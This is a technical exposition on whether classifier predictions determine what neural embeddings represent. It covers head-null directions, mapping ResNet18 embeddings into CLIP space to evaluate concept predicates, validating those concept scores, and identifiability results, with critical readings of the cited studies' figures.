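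The count also depends on having few classes. With the standard ResNet18's 1,000 classes, the class vectors can easily leave no free direction. Some heads with many classes still have directions that are almost null. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, computed the singular values of the last layer of GPT-2 Small, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different directions. This layer of the language model turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, one for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The singular values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th, so about a dozen directions have hardly any direct effect on the logits.

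### Changing coordinates

A change can also affect every embedding at once. Let D be an invertible matrix, and replace every embedding z by Dz. The logits stay the same if the head's matrix changes from W to WD⁻¹, because WD⁻¹Dz = Wz. Similarly, a concept predicate's score stays the same if its vector changes from a to (D⁻¹)ᵀa. Lee and Kondor state the rule for any probe, linear or not: to give the same result, the new probe maps the embedding back to the old coordinates and then applies the old probe.

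Updating the head but not the predicate can produce a wrong truth value. Suppose D divides the third number in the example by 4. The embedding (2, 1, −3), where wheels > ears is false, becomes (2, 1, −0.75). With the old vector a, the score is now 0.75, so the predicate appears to be true. The correct new vector, (1, −0.5, 4), gives −1.5 as before. The head needs no update here because it ignores the third number, so checking the logits would not expose the mistake.

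Margins also depend on the coordinates. The predicate's margin at the original embedding (2, 1, 0.5) was 4/3, but in the new coordinates it is 2/4.15, or about 0.48. The margin differs because the unit of distance along the third axis has changed, while the score and the classifier have stayed the same.

Cosine similarities are harder to preserve than linear scores. The cosine between Dz and a fixed vector p generally differs from the cosine between z and p, and replacing p with Dp usually does not restore it. D preserves all cosines only if it is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with uniform scaling. A strength predicate that compares two cosines still has an exact counterpart in the new coordinates, the linear predicate with the vector (D⁻¹)ᵀa, but this counterpart is generally no longer a comparison of two cosines.

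Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied an invertible matrix to the last embedding of trained networks and the inverse matrix to their heads, which left all predictions unchanged. The cosine between two embeddings changed by 0.13 on average for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and by 0.05 for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

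He also compared each embedding's ten nearest neighbours before and after. Their Jaccard overlap, the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list, averaged 0.72 in both experiments. For two lists of ten, an overlap of 0.72 means that they share between eight and nine neighbours, so Cain overstates the change when he concludes that about 28% of the neighbours changed.

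Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that cosines between learned embeddings can be arbitrary in some linear models, and they caution against using them blindly. In reply, Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, argues that the problem comes from how the embeddings are trained. If training forces every embedding to have length 1, as CLIP's does, he argues, the axes cannot be rescaled without changing those lengths, so the scaling is not arbitrary. He overlooks in his proof that stretching one axis can compensate for shrinking another, but his conclusion holds if the embeddings are varied enough. Normalising only after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected the directions of the vectors.

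Bouhsine's argument supports comparing CLIP's image and text vectors by cosine. It doesn't extend to the ResNet18's embedding, which goes to the head without normalisation. It also doesn't justify the cosine comparison if stored CLIP embeddings are transformed but the text vectors are not.

### Nonlinear heads

A change δ preserves the logits of a nonlinear head h at an embedding z exactly when h(z + δ) = h(z), and a δ that satisfies this at one embedding may not at another. Suppose the truck logit in the example were z₁ + ReLU(z₃) instead of z₁. At (2, 1, −3), the third number can rise by up to 3 without changing the logit, but a rise of 3.5 increases it by 0.5. At (2, 1, 0.5), any change to the third number changes the logit.

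The usual substitute for W is the Jacobian of the head at z, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each number in the embedding. If the Jacobian maps δ to zero, a very small step in that direction barely changes the logits, but a long step can still change them a lot. For example, the Jacobian of z₁ + z₂² at z₂ = 0 is zero in the second direction, but a step of 2 in that direction increases the function by 4.

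If ReLU is the head's only nonlinearity, the head is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so moving along a null direction of the Jacobian preserves the logits until the first unit switches. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, derive a parallel result for edits to a network's weights. They split the change in output into a part computed with every unit's slope held fixed and a remainder due to changing slopes. In one small ReLU network, edits in directions where the first part is zero could be about 300 times as long as edits in generic directions while keeping the outputs nearly constant. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, they found only approximate null directions within single layers.

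Two measurements suggest that nonlinear models also have many directions in which a small change to an internal vector barely affects the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86% to 94% of a random change to a language model's internal vector falls in the null space of the local Jacobian. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) examines a 256-dimensional embedding of particle-detector events and a head that predicts direction. For most events, small changes to the embedding in most directions barely affect the head's prediction. The direction of a linear probe for charge is almost perpendicular to the one the head is most sensitive to (cosine at most 0.1). Both results are local, so they don't show how far a vector can move before the output changes.

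With a nonlinear head, the top class is still preserved exactly when every logit gap stays positive, but the region for a class no longer has flat faces. The method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximates the head by a linear one, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the prediction flips. This distance is only an upper bound on the margin, because a shorter path may exist. A guarantee requires a bound L on how much a gap can change per unit of distance. A gap of size g then stays positive while ‖δ‖ < g/L. If L is loose, the safe distance may be too small to be useful.

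### When the head is not the only reader

A head-null change preserves the model's output only if the embedding affects the output through the head alone. *Task Adaptation Through Guidance in Frozen Feature Upsampling* (Wang, 2026) studies a system that violates this condition. The system performs segmentation, assigning a class to every pixel. A frozen encoder, DINOv2, computes a coarse grid of embeddings with 384 numbers each. A frozen upsampler, JAFAR, expands the grid to a finer one, and a frozen linear classifier computes logits at each fine position.

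JAFAR computes each fine embedding as a weighted average of the coarse ones. It derives the weights from both the image and the coarse embeddings, so the coarse embeddings affect the output through the weights as well as through the values being averaged.

Wang trains a small network that adds a δ to each coarse embedding, and projects every δ so that the classifier's matrix sends it to zero. The classifier would therefore compute the same logits from the coarse grid as before. The segmentation still improved. Mean intersection over union (mIoU), the standard measure of how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, rose by 1.40 percentage points on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and by 1.99 on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes.

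If the weights stay fixed, adding δ to the values cannot change the result, because a weighted average of head-null vectors is also head-null. Any change must come from the weights. Wang confirmed this on the trained VOC models by using the original embeddings for one role and the changed ones for the other:

| Embeddings used for the weights | Embeddings used as values | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 84.343% |
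| original | changed | 84.343% |
| changed | original | 85.745% |
| changed | changed | 85.745% |

With a second upsampler, AnyUp, head-null changes raised the score by 1.38 points on VOC and 1.44 on Cityscapes. The evidence comes from one encoder, two upsamplers and three training runs per setting, which is a narrow basis for general claims about segmentation. But the experiment only has to show that the output can change, and the swaps leave little doubt about how the change reaches the output.

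This is consistent with Theorem 1. With a cut at the coarse grid, the head is nonlinear and includes the upsampler, so the final linear classifier is only part of it. In the ResNet18 with the usual cut, only the linear layer uses z, so Wδ = 0 preserves the layer's output.

Language models offer a second example. Before GPT-2's final linear layer, a step called LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A change in a direction that the linear layer maps to zero can still increase the standard deviation and so shrink all the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Small that work this way. These neurons write almost entirely into the dozen or so directions that the linear layer maps nearly to zero, yet they substantially affect the model's confidence, while rarely changing the predicted token.

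The three-dimensional example shows the same effect if a step before the head divides the embedding by its length. Moving the embedding from (2, 1, 0.5) to (2, 1, −3) then reduces the logits from 0.87 and 0.44 to 0.53 and 0.27. The prediction is still truck, but its softmax probability falls from 61% to 57%.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports a similar effect for some directions that another model's last layer nearly ignores, though other such directions had a negligible effect on confidence. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation directly in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced every LayerNorm in GPT-2 Medium with a linear step and retrained the model briefly. Fixing the activation of any of the three strongest confidence neurons at its average made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect on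 those of the model without LayerNorm.

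## Another model's embedding can stand in for the classifier's

The ResNet18 has no text encoder, so the word "wheels" has no vector in its embedding space. CLIP's text encoder can supply one, but only in CLIP's space. Moayeri and colleagues therefore map the classifier's embedding into CLIP's space and read the concepts there. This deliberately replaces z with another vector, which raises the questions of whether the resulting concept scores still describe the classifier and whether they describe the picture.

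### Fitting the alignment map

Write e(x) for the classifier's embedding of an image x and g(x) for CLIP's. Moayeri and colleagues pass N training images through both encoders and look for the matrix M and the vector d that minimise

(1/N) Σ ‖M e(x) + d − g(x)‖².

Fitting the alignment map is ordinary least-squares regression, with one regression for each number in CLIP's embedding. It needs only pairs of embeddings, with no labels. The fitted map sends z to Mz + d. The map is restricted to this affine form because a more flexible function might change what the embedding means. For example, a deep network placed between the two spaces could learn to detect wheels by itself.

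They measured the fit by R², the share of the variance in the target embedding that the map predicts on new images. They also measured retained accuracy, which is the accuracy of the target model's head on mapped embeddings divided by its accuracy on the target model's own embeddings. R² was above 0.6 for many pairs of models, and embeddings mapped to CLIP from various ImageNet models retained much of CLIP's accuracy. In one set of tests, a random fifth of ImageNet's training images was enough to reach full accuracy. Mapping from CLIP to other models worked less well, probably because CLIP's embedding has fewer dimensions than most.

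After the mapping, CLIP's text vectors can serve as the classifier for an image model that was never trained on text. On a task with 17 broad ImageNet categories, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy. Most models did barely better than chance at recognising digits, which are of little use for identifying ImageNet classes.

What the map preserves also depends on how it was trained, so a map can be good at classes and poor at other concepts. Moayeri and colleagues trained an alternative map to get ImageNet classes right instead of reproducing CLIP's embeddings. It did about 5% better on tasks related to ImageNet and about 11% worse on unrelated ones, such as textures and hair colour.

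### Two cosines become one half-space

Let q₁ and q₂ be the CLIP text vectors for wheels and ears, each scaled to length 1, and let u = Mz + d be the mapped embedding. The length of u cancels when one compares the two cosines, just as the length of z did, so wheels > ears is true when

(q₁ − q₂)·u > 0.

Substituting Mz + d for u gives

Mᵀ(q₁ − q₂)·z + (q₁ − q₂)·d > 0.

This is a half-space in the ResNet18's embedding space, with normal vector Mᵀ(q₁ − q₂). The boundary passes through the origin in CLIP's space, but in the ResNet18's space d usually shifts it away from the origin.

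Suppose, for example, that M doubles the first coordinate and keeps the second, and that d = (0, 1). Let q₁ = (1, 0) represent wheels and q₂ = (0.6, 0.8) represent ears. The normal vector is (0.8, −0.8) and the constant is −0.8, so the predicate reduces to z₁ > z₂ + 1. The embedding (3, 1) maps to (6, 2), whose cosines with wheels and ears are 0.95 and 0.82, so the predicate is true. The embedding (1.5, 1) maps to (3, 2), whose cosines are 0.83 and 0.94, so the predicate is false.

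The predicate depends on x only through e(x), so Theorem 1 applies however well or badly the map fits.

### Faithful alignment

Mangal and colleagues call two embedding spaces faithfully aligned if there is a map r with

r(e(x)) = g(x) for every input x.

With such a map, every concept score computed from the mapped embedding equals the score computed from CLIP's own.

Such a map exists if and only if any two inputs with the same classifier embedding also have the same CLIP embedding. The proof is the same as for predicates on images, with g in place of the predicate.

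An affine map has to meet a stronger condition. Suppose four images have the classifier embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first and last have the same sum as the middle two, and an affine map preserves this relation. If the four CLIP embeddings violate it, no affine map is faithful, although a nonlinear one could be. In a 512-dimensional space, an affine map can usually fit up to 513 images perfectly, so a perfect fit on a few hundred images isn't evidence that the map is faithful on others.

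Mangal and colleagues describe faithful alignment as losing no information between the spaces, but their definition only requires that CLIP's embedding be recoverable from the classifier's. The classifier may distinguish images that CLIP embeds identically, and the map from its space to CLIP's then discards that difference.

To preserve one strength predicate, (q₁ − q₂)·(M e(x) + d) and (q₁ − q₂)·g(x) only have to be both positive or both not positive. Only the part of the map's error along q₁ − q₂ can change the predicate's truth value. In the example, the embedding (3, 1) maps to (6, 2). If CLIP's own embedding of that image were (12, 4), the map would be off by 6.3, but the predicate would be true for both embeddings. If CLIP's embedding were (6, 3.1), the error would be only 1.1, but the predicate would be false for it.

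### The test on RIVAL10

Mangal and colleagues fitted an affine map from the ResNet18's embeddings to CLIP's on RIVAL10's 21,000 training images. On the test images, R² was 0.786 and the mean squared error was 0.963. These figures agree if Mangal and colleagues, like Moayeri and colleagues, rescaled the embeddings to a variance of 4.5, since 1 − 0.963/4.5 = 0.786. The map leaves about 21% of the variance unexplained, so its typical error is about 46% as large as a CLIP embedding's typical deviation from the average. R² pools all 512 dimensions, so it doesn't show how large the error is along any particular q₁ − q₂.

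They validated the 522 strength predicates on each class's test images twice, first with CLIP's own image embeddings and then with mapped ResNet18 embeddings. They published the rates for truck and car as heatmaps, without exact figures. The results were similar for both kinds of embedding, and the rates were mostly high except for the truck predicates involving text. They report that the other classes looked similar.

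Their later verification of CLIP gives a rough idea of what "high" means. It was limited to predicates that held on more than 95% of the training images, and it covered 37 of the 72 predicates for truck and 32 of the 45 for car. This suggests that about half of the truck predicates missed the 95% mark, though only 12 of the 72 involve text.

Two photographs show that the learned map is not faithful. CLIP correctly classifies the first as a plane, but the ResNet18 predicts ship, and so does CLIP's head when it receives the mapped ResNet18 embedding. CLIP correctly classifies the second as a ship, but the ResNet18 predicts frog, and CLIP's head again does the same with the mapped embedding. If the mapped embeddings had equalled CLIP's own, CLIP's head would have classified both photographs correctly.

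These photographs rule out only the map that Mangal and colleagues learned, but their definition requires only that some map work. The R² of 0.786 is broader evidence against a faithful affine map, because if one existed, least squares on 21,000 images should have found it and given an R² close to 1.

They reply that the map doesn't need to be faithful. Any concept scores need statistical validation, including CLIP's own, so one can validate the mapped scores directly and use them if they pass. The logic is sound, since none of the proofs assumes a faithful map. The mapped embedding may even have an advantage. In both counterexamples, it reproduced the ResNet18's mistake, so it carried information about the ResNet18 that CLIP's own embedding lacks. The reply therefore depends on how good the validation is.

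### Do the scores measure the concept or the class?

Because the validation groups images by class, scores that depend only on the class can pass it. Suppose we give an attribute a score of 1 if it is on the list for the class that the ResNet18 predicts, and 0 otherwise. All of these scores fit in a table with ten rows, one for each class. Whenever the prediction is right, every predicate for that class holds. The ResNet18 classifies 96.73% of the test images correctly, so these scores would satisfy the predicates at least that often on average.

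Moayeri and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing mapped scores with RIVAL10's attribute labels for each image. For a ResNet-50, the average AUROC across 28 attributes was 0.8, with the highest values for parts of objects and the lowest for colours. AUROC is the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. However, this test also mixes images from different classes. Most images with wheels show cars or trucks, and most without wheels don't, so a score for "vehicle" would also do well at detecting wheels. Attributes and classes are closely tied in this dataset. A linear classifier given only the true attribute labels identified the class 94.5% of the time.

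Separating the two explanations requires comparing images of the same class with and without the part. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) did this for CLIP's own embeddings in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. They chose a part typical of one class and absent from another, and compared the average CLIP score for the part in three groups of images. The datasets cover monuments (MonumAI), birds (CUB) and everyday objects (ImageNet).

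| Dataset | Typical class, part present | Typical class, part absent | Other class, part absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is how often, within the typical class, images without the part had a higher average score than images with it. A score unrelated to the part would fail about half the time. The scores reflect the class far more than the part. On ImageNet, removing the part lowered the score by 0.17, and changing the class lowered it by a further 4.36.

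These are scores for single concepts, and Kazmierczak and colleagues did not test RIVAL10 or mapped embeddings. But comparing two concepts wouldn't remove the problem. If every truck scores high for wheels and low for ears because it is a truck, wheels > ears is true whether or not the picture shows wheels.

Hu and colleagues imperceptibly altered images of other classes until the mapped ResNet18 classified them as trucks. Most of the predicates expected of trucks then held for these images, although they still showed animals, planes and so on. If the scores are only meant to describe the classifier, it is fair to reply that they correctly describe what the encoder computed, and that the encoder was wrong about the wheels. But if "wheels" mostly means "resembles a truck", then "if the model predicts truck, wheels > ears" is nearly equivalent to "the model predicts truck when the embedding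 resembles a truck".

### CLIP's errors about concepts

Other recent studies compare CLIP's concept scores with human labels. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses four datasets: synthetic 3D scenes (Shapes3d), celebrity faces (CelebA), skin lesions (Derma) and birds (CUB). The table gives the average AUROC over the concepts in each dataset.

| Dataset | Cosine with CLIP's text vectors | CLIP's embedding plus 340 labelled images | Network trained on all concept labels |
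|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Derma | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| CUB | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The method in the middle column is a Gaussian process, which predicts a concept from labelled images with similar embeddings. It uses the same kind of CLIP embedding as the first column, so the embedding must contain much of the information, but the text vectors are poor at extracting it. Even a faithful alignment map would therefore have the same problem, and a few hundred labelled images might help more than a closer fit to CLIP.

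The first column probably understates how well strength predicates work. Some images may score higher than others against every caption, which lowers the AUROC of a single concept but cancels out when one compares two concepts within the same image.

In an earlier study, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) turned CLIP's scores into yes-or-no labels and compared them with the experts' labels. Precision (the share of CLIP's positive labels that were right) and recall (the share of the true positives it found) were 53% and 58% on birds, 58% and 65% on faces, and only 32% and 30% on the synthetic scenes. CLIP has surely seen plenty of colours and shapes, so Debole and colleagues suspect that it did worst on the synthetic scenes because they are so unlike its training images.

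In one example from *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), the paper's method listed a hammock and a paddleboard for a picture of the sea, although neither was visible. But the method multiplies the image's concept scores by those of the predicted class, so the class may have contributed these concepts directly.

Concepts that combine several others are harder still. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that if a space like CLIP's represents basic objects ideally, cosine similarity cannot also handle negation, spatial relations, or which object has which attribute. They first show that the ideal vector for a picture of two objects combines the vectors for each. This step treats the sum of all the concept vectors as approximately zero, so the result concerns an idealised space. Still, it is consistent with image searches by Moayeri and colleagues,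 in which CLIP's text encoder often ignored negations. They got better results by encoding each concept separately and setting a threshold for each.

Brody (2023), in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, reaches a similar conclusion under the stricter requirement that every true description have cosine 1 with the image and every false one −1. He recommends using CLIP only for basic categories and combining them in a separate logical system. Con_spec already does this, since its "not", "and" and "or" operate on truth values. Mangal and colleagues also suggest encoding a phrase such as "wheels and metallic" as a single concept vector, which would lose that advantage.

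### Locating errors in the encoder or the head

For images that the ResNet18 gets wrong and CLIP gets right, Hu and colleagues use the alignment map to decide whether the ResNet18's encoder or head is responsible for the mistake. They run CLIP's head on the mapped ResNet18 embedding and on CLIP's own embedding of the image. If the predicted classes differ, they count an encoder error, because the ResNet18's embedding seems to be wrong. If the classes agree, they count a head error, because the embedding was good enough for CLIP's head. If an image involves both kinds of error, they count only the encoder error, since repairing the encoder would require updating the head anyway.

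The ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of them correctly. The rule attributed 61 of those 145 ResNet18 errors (42%) to the encoder and 84 (58%) to the head. For adversarial images, altered imperceptibly to mislead the ResNet18, it attributed 93.27% of the errors to the encoder.

CLIP's head picks the class whose caption vector t has the largest t·(Mz + d), so it acts on z as a second linear head. The rule considers only images that CLIP classifies correctly, so CLIP's answer on its own embedding is always the true class. An encoder error therefore means that both linear heads misclassify z, and a head error means that only the classifier's own head does. A third linear head might still succeed where both fail, so an encoder error doesn't establish that the embedding lacks the necessary information.

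To test the rule, Hu and colleagues randomised some weights in one part of the network and checked where the rule placed the resulting errors. When they damaged layers throughout the encoder's convolutional part, the rule attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they damaged the head, it attributed 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. The rule did worse when they damaged only one late residual group, attributing most of the mistakes to the intact head. The second-head view offers an explanation, since a different linear head could still find the right class from the damaged embeddings of those images.

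The experiment with the damaged head also shows how good the map is, provided the same map was used throughout. The encoder was intact, so the 101 encoder errors, only about 2% of the 4,672 errors, are images that the second head misclassifies from a normal embedding. The original ResNet18 had only 61 encoder errors, so its head must have classified at least 40 of these 101 images correctly. For those images, the embedding was usable, and the error came from mapping it and reading it with the second head. Some of the 61 original encoder errors may have the same cause.

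They also looked for the concepts behind the errors by comparing how often each predicate held for correctly classified and misclassified images of trucks. For encoder errors, the rates of ten predicates relevant to trucks, mostly involving wheels or text, differed by 0.25 to 0.45. For head errors, only two rates differed by more than 0.2. This pattern is expected, but there were only 8 encoder errors and 14 head errors, and one image out of 8 changes a rate by 0.125. The comparison is also partly circular, because the rule selects encoder errors by their position in the same mapped space where the predicates are evaluated.

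A bad map can make a sound embedding look wrong, and the rule also needs CLIP to classify the image correctly. Hu and colleagues found that their version of CLIP was only 14.8% accurate under changes in brightness, so the rule would be of little use there. Unusual colours also lowered CLIP's accuracy, from 81.02% to 51.25% in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), where a yellow eggplant, for example, drifted towards lemon.

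### Detecting errors at run time

When the classifier is in use, nobody knows the true class, so Hu and colleagues developed a check that doesn't need it. For each new image, they evaluate every strength predicate on the mapped embedding. They compare the pattern of true and false values with two stored patterns for the predicted class, one from normal images and one from faulty ones. A stored pattern contains the predicates that held for at least 60% of its images. If the new pattern overlaps more with the one from faulty images, the system raises an alarm. They built the stored patterns from 75% of the test images and evaluated the check on the rest.

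| Type of fault | Faulty images caught | Normal images passed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack, limit per pixel value | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB attack, limit per pixel value | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM attack, limit per pixel value | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| PGD attack, limit on total change | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3% | 95.1% |

Hu and colleagues summarise the detection accuracy as about 80% for both attacks and misclassifications. For the first three attacks, this is right if half of the images are faulty, because the two columns then average 80%. The low detection rate for the fourth attack matters little, because the attack hardly changed the images and the ResNet18 still classified 96.3% of them correctly.

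The 80% figure is hard to support for ordinary misclassifications. The overall catch rate was 16.3%, but the reported rates for individual classes range from 50% to 100%. An overall rate cannot be lower than every class's rate, so at least one set of figures must be wrong or measure something else. If the overall figures are right, the check would catch about 27 of the 163 mistakes in the full test set and raise about 237 false alarms.

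A simpler check for these mistakes, which they did not test, would raise an alarm whenever the ResNet18's head and the second linear head disagree. It needs the same alignment map and, by their counts, would have caught all 84 head errors, or 58% of the 145 mistakes that the rule could evaluate. It would probably do little against attacks, because both heads misclassify most attacked embeddings and may well assign them the same wrong class.

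## Predictions do not determine what the embedding represents

A concept score computed from an embedding describes one particular encoder. The fact that a classifier recognises trucks does not show that its embedding represents wheels, because many different pairs of encoder and head compute the same classifier, and their embeddings may differ in whether they represent wheels.

### The fibre criterion

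Choose a class M of encoder-head pairs to consider, such as all the pairs that some architecture can realise. Each pair (e, h) computes a classifier f = h∘e. The fibre over f is the set of all pairs in M that compute f. Let R be a property of encoders, such as "a linear probe can read wheels from the embedding". The classifier determines R if there is a rule R̄ with

R(e) = R̄(h∘e) for every pair (e, h) in M.

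Sevetlidis proves that such a rule exists if and only if R is constant on every fibre.

The proof is the same as for predicates on images, with pairs in place of images. If R is constant on every fibre, R̄(f) is the value that R takes on the fibre over f.

Accuracy and training loss depend on the network only through its predictions, so they can't determine a property that the predictions leave open.

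### Adding a number that the head ignores

To show that a property varies within a fibre, Sevetlidis takes any pair (e, h) and any function q of the input, and defines a new pair:

e⁺(x) = (e(x), q(x)) and h⁺(u, v) = h(u).

The new head discards v, so h⁺(e⁺(x)) = h(e(x)) for every x. With a linear head, this means adding a column of zeros to W, so the new axis is a head-null direction. The embedding now contains q(x), whatever q is.

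In the three-dimensional example from earlier, z₃ affects wheels > ears but not the logits. Suppose that one encoder maps a photograph to (2, 1, 0.5) and another maps it to (2, 1, −3). Both networks predict truck with the same logits, but "if truck, then wheels > ears" is true for the first network and false for the second. Even if the two networks have the same logits for every possible photograph, one can satisfy this specification while the other violates it.

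Someone might object that the construction makes the embedding longer. With ten classes and 512 dimensions, that isn't necessary. Let n be a head-null direction of length 1, and replace e(x) by

e(x) − (n·e(x))n + q(x)n.

The embedding still has 512 numbers and the logits are unchanged, but a probe with the vector n now recovers q(x) exactly. Some of these embeddings have negative entries, which a ResNet18 cannot produce in its embedding. The answer therefore depends on M, and a smaller M can have smaller fibres.

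Sevetlidis gives an example in which restricting M is enough. Suppose every head in M gives different outputs for any two different embeddings that occur. Then an encoder maps a picture and its mirror image to the same embedding exactly when the classifier gives the same output for both, so the predictions determine whether the embedding is invariant to mirroring. The appended number violates the condition if it differs between the picture and its mirror image, because the head then gives the same output for two different embeddings.

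One can also determine whether the property holds by measuring the embedding directly, or by specifying a training procedure that selects a single encoder and head for each classifier. In the second case, the conclusion is about the pair that the procedure selects.

### Faces and waterbirds

Sevetlidis carried out the construction on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. He trained a ResNet-18 to recognise smiling, and it reached an accuracy of 0.9299 on 19,962 test images. Then, separately for each of the other 39 labelled attributes, he appended the attribute to the 512-number embedding, gave it zero weight in the head, and trained linear probes for it before and after the change.

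Every smile logit stayed exactly the same. The probes' AUROC rose to 1.000 for every attribute, by 0.137 on average. The gain was largest for big lips (from 0.680) and smallest for baldness (from 0.977). Appending a random number or a shuffled copy of the attribute made practically no difference.

A probe can obviously recover a label that someone has just added to its input, and Sevetlidis presents the result as an illustration of the algebra. The "before" figures are more informative about ordinary networks. He had trained the network only on smiling, starting from ImageNet weights. Probes on the original embedding could still recognise eyeglasses with an AUROC of 0.973 and the label "male" with 0.949, figures that one could not have predicted from the smile logits.

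The appended attributes were human annotations, so the new encoder needs more than the photograph as input. The argument doesn't depend on this, because on CIFAR-10 Sevetlidis appended a colour histogram, which can be computed from the pixels. A probe that identified how an image had been altered (by flipping, recolouring, cropping or rotating) improved from 59.5% to 62.5%. With a learned embedding of such alterations, it reached 79.1%. The class predictions were identical in all three cases.

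He also compared networks whose differences came from training. The Waterbirds task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images with a water or land background. The background is a nuisance variable that the classifier should ignore. He trained ResNet-18s with ordinary training and with several added constraints, using ten random seeds for each. For each constrained method, he selected the version closest to the ordinary model in validation accuracy and loss.

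| Training | Test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Background probe | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 87.7% | 59.0% | 88.7% | 35.7 |
| bottleneck | 88.3% | 55.2% | 82.1% | 1.9 |
| variational bottleneck | 88.8% | 54.5% | 85.5% | 1.8 |
| invariance to altered images | 89.0% | 63.1% | 89.3% | 20.8 |
| supervised contrastive | 88.8% | 60.0% | 89.3% | 18.7 |

Effective rank is roughly the number of directions over which the embeddings spread. The bottlenecks reduced it from about 36 to 2, while test accuracy stayed within 1.3 points. Even then, a probe could predict the background from the embeddings with a balanced accuracy above 80%. Another variant used adversarial training to remove the background, but this lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.37 points.

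Matched accuracy is a much weaker condition than equal predictions, because these networks may be wrong about different birds. Their accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background ranges from 54.5% to 63.1%, though this varies widely between seeds. The study shows that accuracy doesn't determine the embedding's properties, but it doesn't show that those properties vary within a single fibre.

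Sevetlidis also lists pairs of trained CelebA models that disagree on fewer than 5% of predictions. Within each pair, the probe results differ by only 0.011 to 0.026. Trained networks that make nearly the same predictions may therefore differ much less than the construction allows, at least in what a probe can read from them.

### Embeddings rearranged into elephants

Appending a number leaves the old embedding intact inside the new one. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied how far the whole embedding can change. They began with a two-layer linear network, W₂W₁x, where W₁x is the embedding and W₂ is the head. They derived formulas for all the weights that minimise the training error, including solutions that differ by more than a change of coordinates.

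Without further constraints, the embeddings of the training inputs can be arranged in almost any way. Braun and colleagues moved randomly through the set of solutions and tested a linear decoder trained on the starting embedding. The decoder's error grew quickly, although the network still solved the task equally well. A concept vector fitted to one solution can be useless for another.

They then used a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units, trained to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST. Its hidden values for 1,024 training images form a square table that can be displayed as a picture. They optimised the network again until this picture resembled two elephants, while requiring the predicted class of every image in the training set to stay the same.

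The constraint in the elephant example is looser than in Sevetlidis's construction, because it fixes only the predicted classes on the training set, not the logits. Braun and colleagues therefore also tried changes that preserve the function exactly. For example, they added hidden units with zero outgoing weights, which is the same as appending q(x), or duplicated units and halved the outgoing weights of both copies. These changes still altered which images had similar embeddings.

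These freedoms have a cost, which may explain why trained networks are less arbitrary. In the linear case, random errors in W₂ get multiplied by the embeddings, and random errors in W₁ get multiplied by W₂. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss therefore grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where the columns of X are the training inputs. The solutions that minimise this sum all have the same inner products between embeddings, so their embeddings differ only by a rotation or reflection. Noise in the inputs has no such effect, because it passes through the product W₂W₁ and the loss then depends only on the function. Good performance on new data doesn't pin down the embedding either.

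In the MNIST networks, adding, rescaling or duplicating hidden units also made the test error rise faster when Braun and colleagues added noise to the weights. If training favours small weights, it may favour embeddings that reflect the task. But that would be a result of training, and one would need evidence for it in the network at hand.

### When equal logits do determine the embedding

Lee and Kondor prove a result that points the other way. Take two linear heads without constants, W and W′, each with n rows and d columns, and two encoders e and e′ with d-dimensional embeddings. Suppose that

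- both heads have full column rank, meaning that neither has a head-null direction other than zero;
- the embeddings e(x) span the whole d-dimensional space;
- the logits agree, so W′e′(x) = We(x) for every input x.

Then there is exactly one invertible matrix G such that e′(x) = Ge(x) for every x, and W′ = WG⁻¹.

Lee and Kondor prove this by selecting d independent rows of the head, but the pseudoinverse gives a shorter proof. Since W′ has full column rank, its pseudoinverse L satisfies LW′ = I. Multiplying the logit equation W′e′(x) = We(x) by L gives e′(x) = LWe(x), so G = LW is the required map. Substituting Ge(x) for e′(x) in the logit equation gives W′Ge(x) = We(x) for every x. Because the embeddings span the space, W′G = W. Since W has rank d, G must also have rank d, so it is invertible. Any matrix that maps every e(x) to e′(x) agrees with G on a spanning set, so it equals G.

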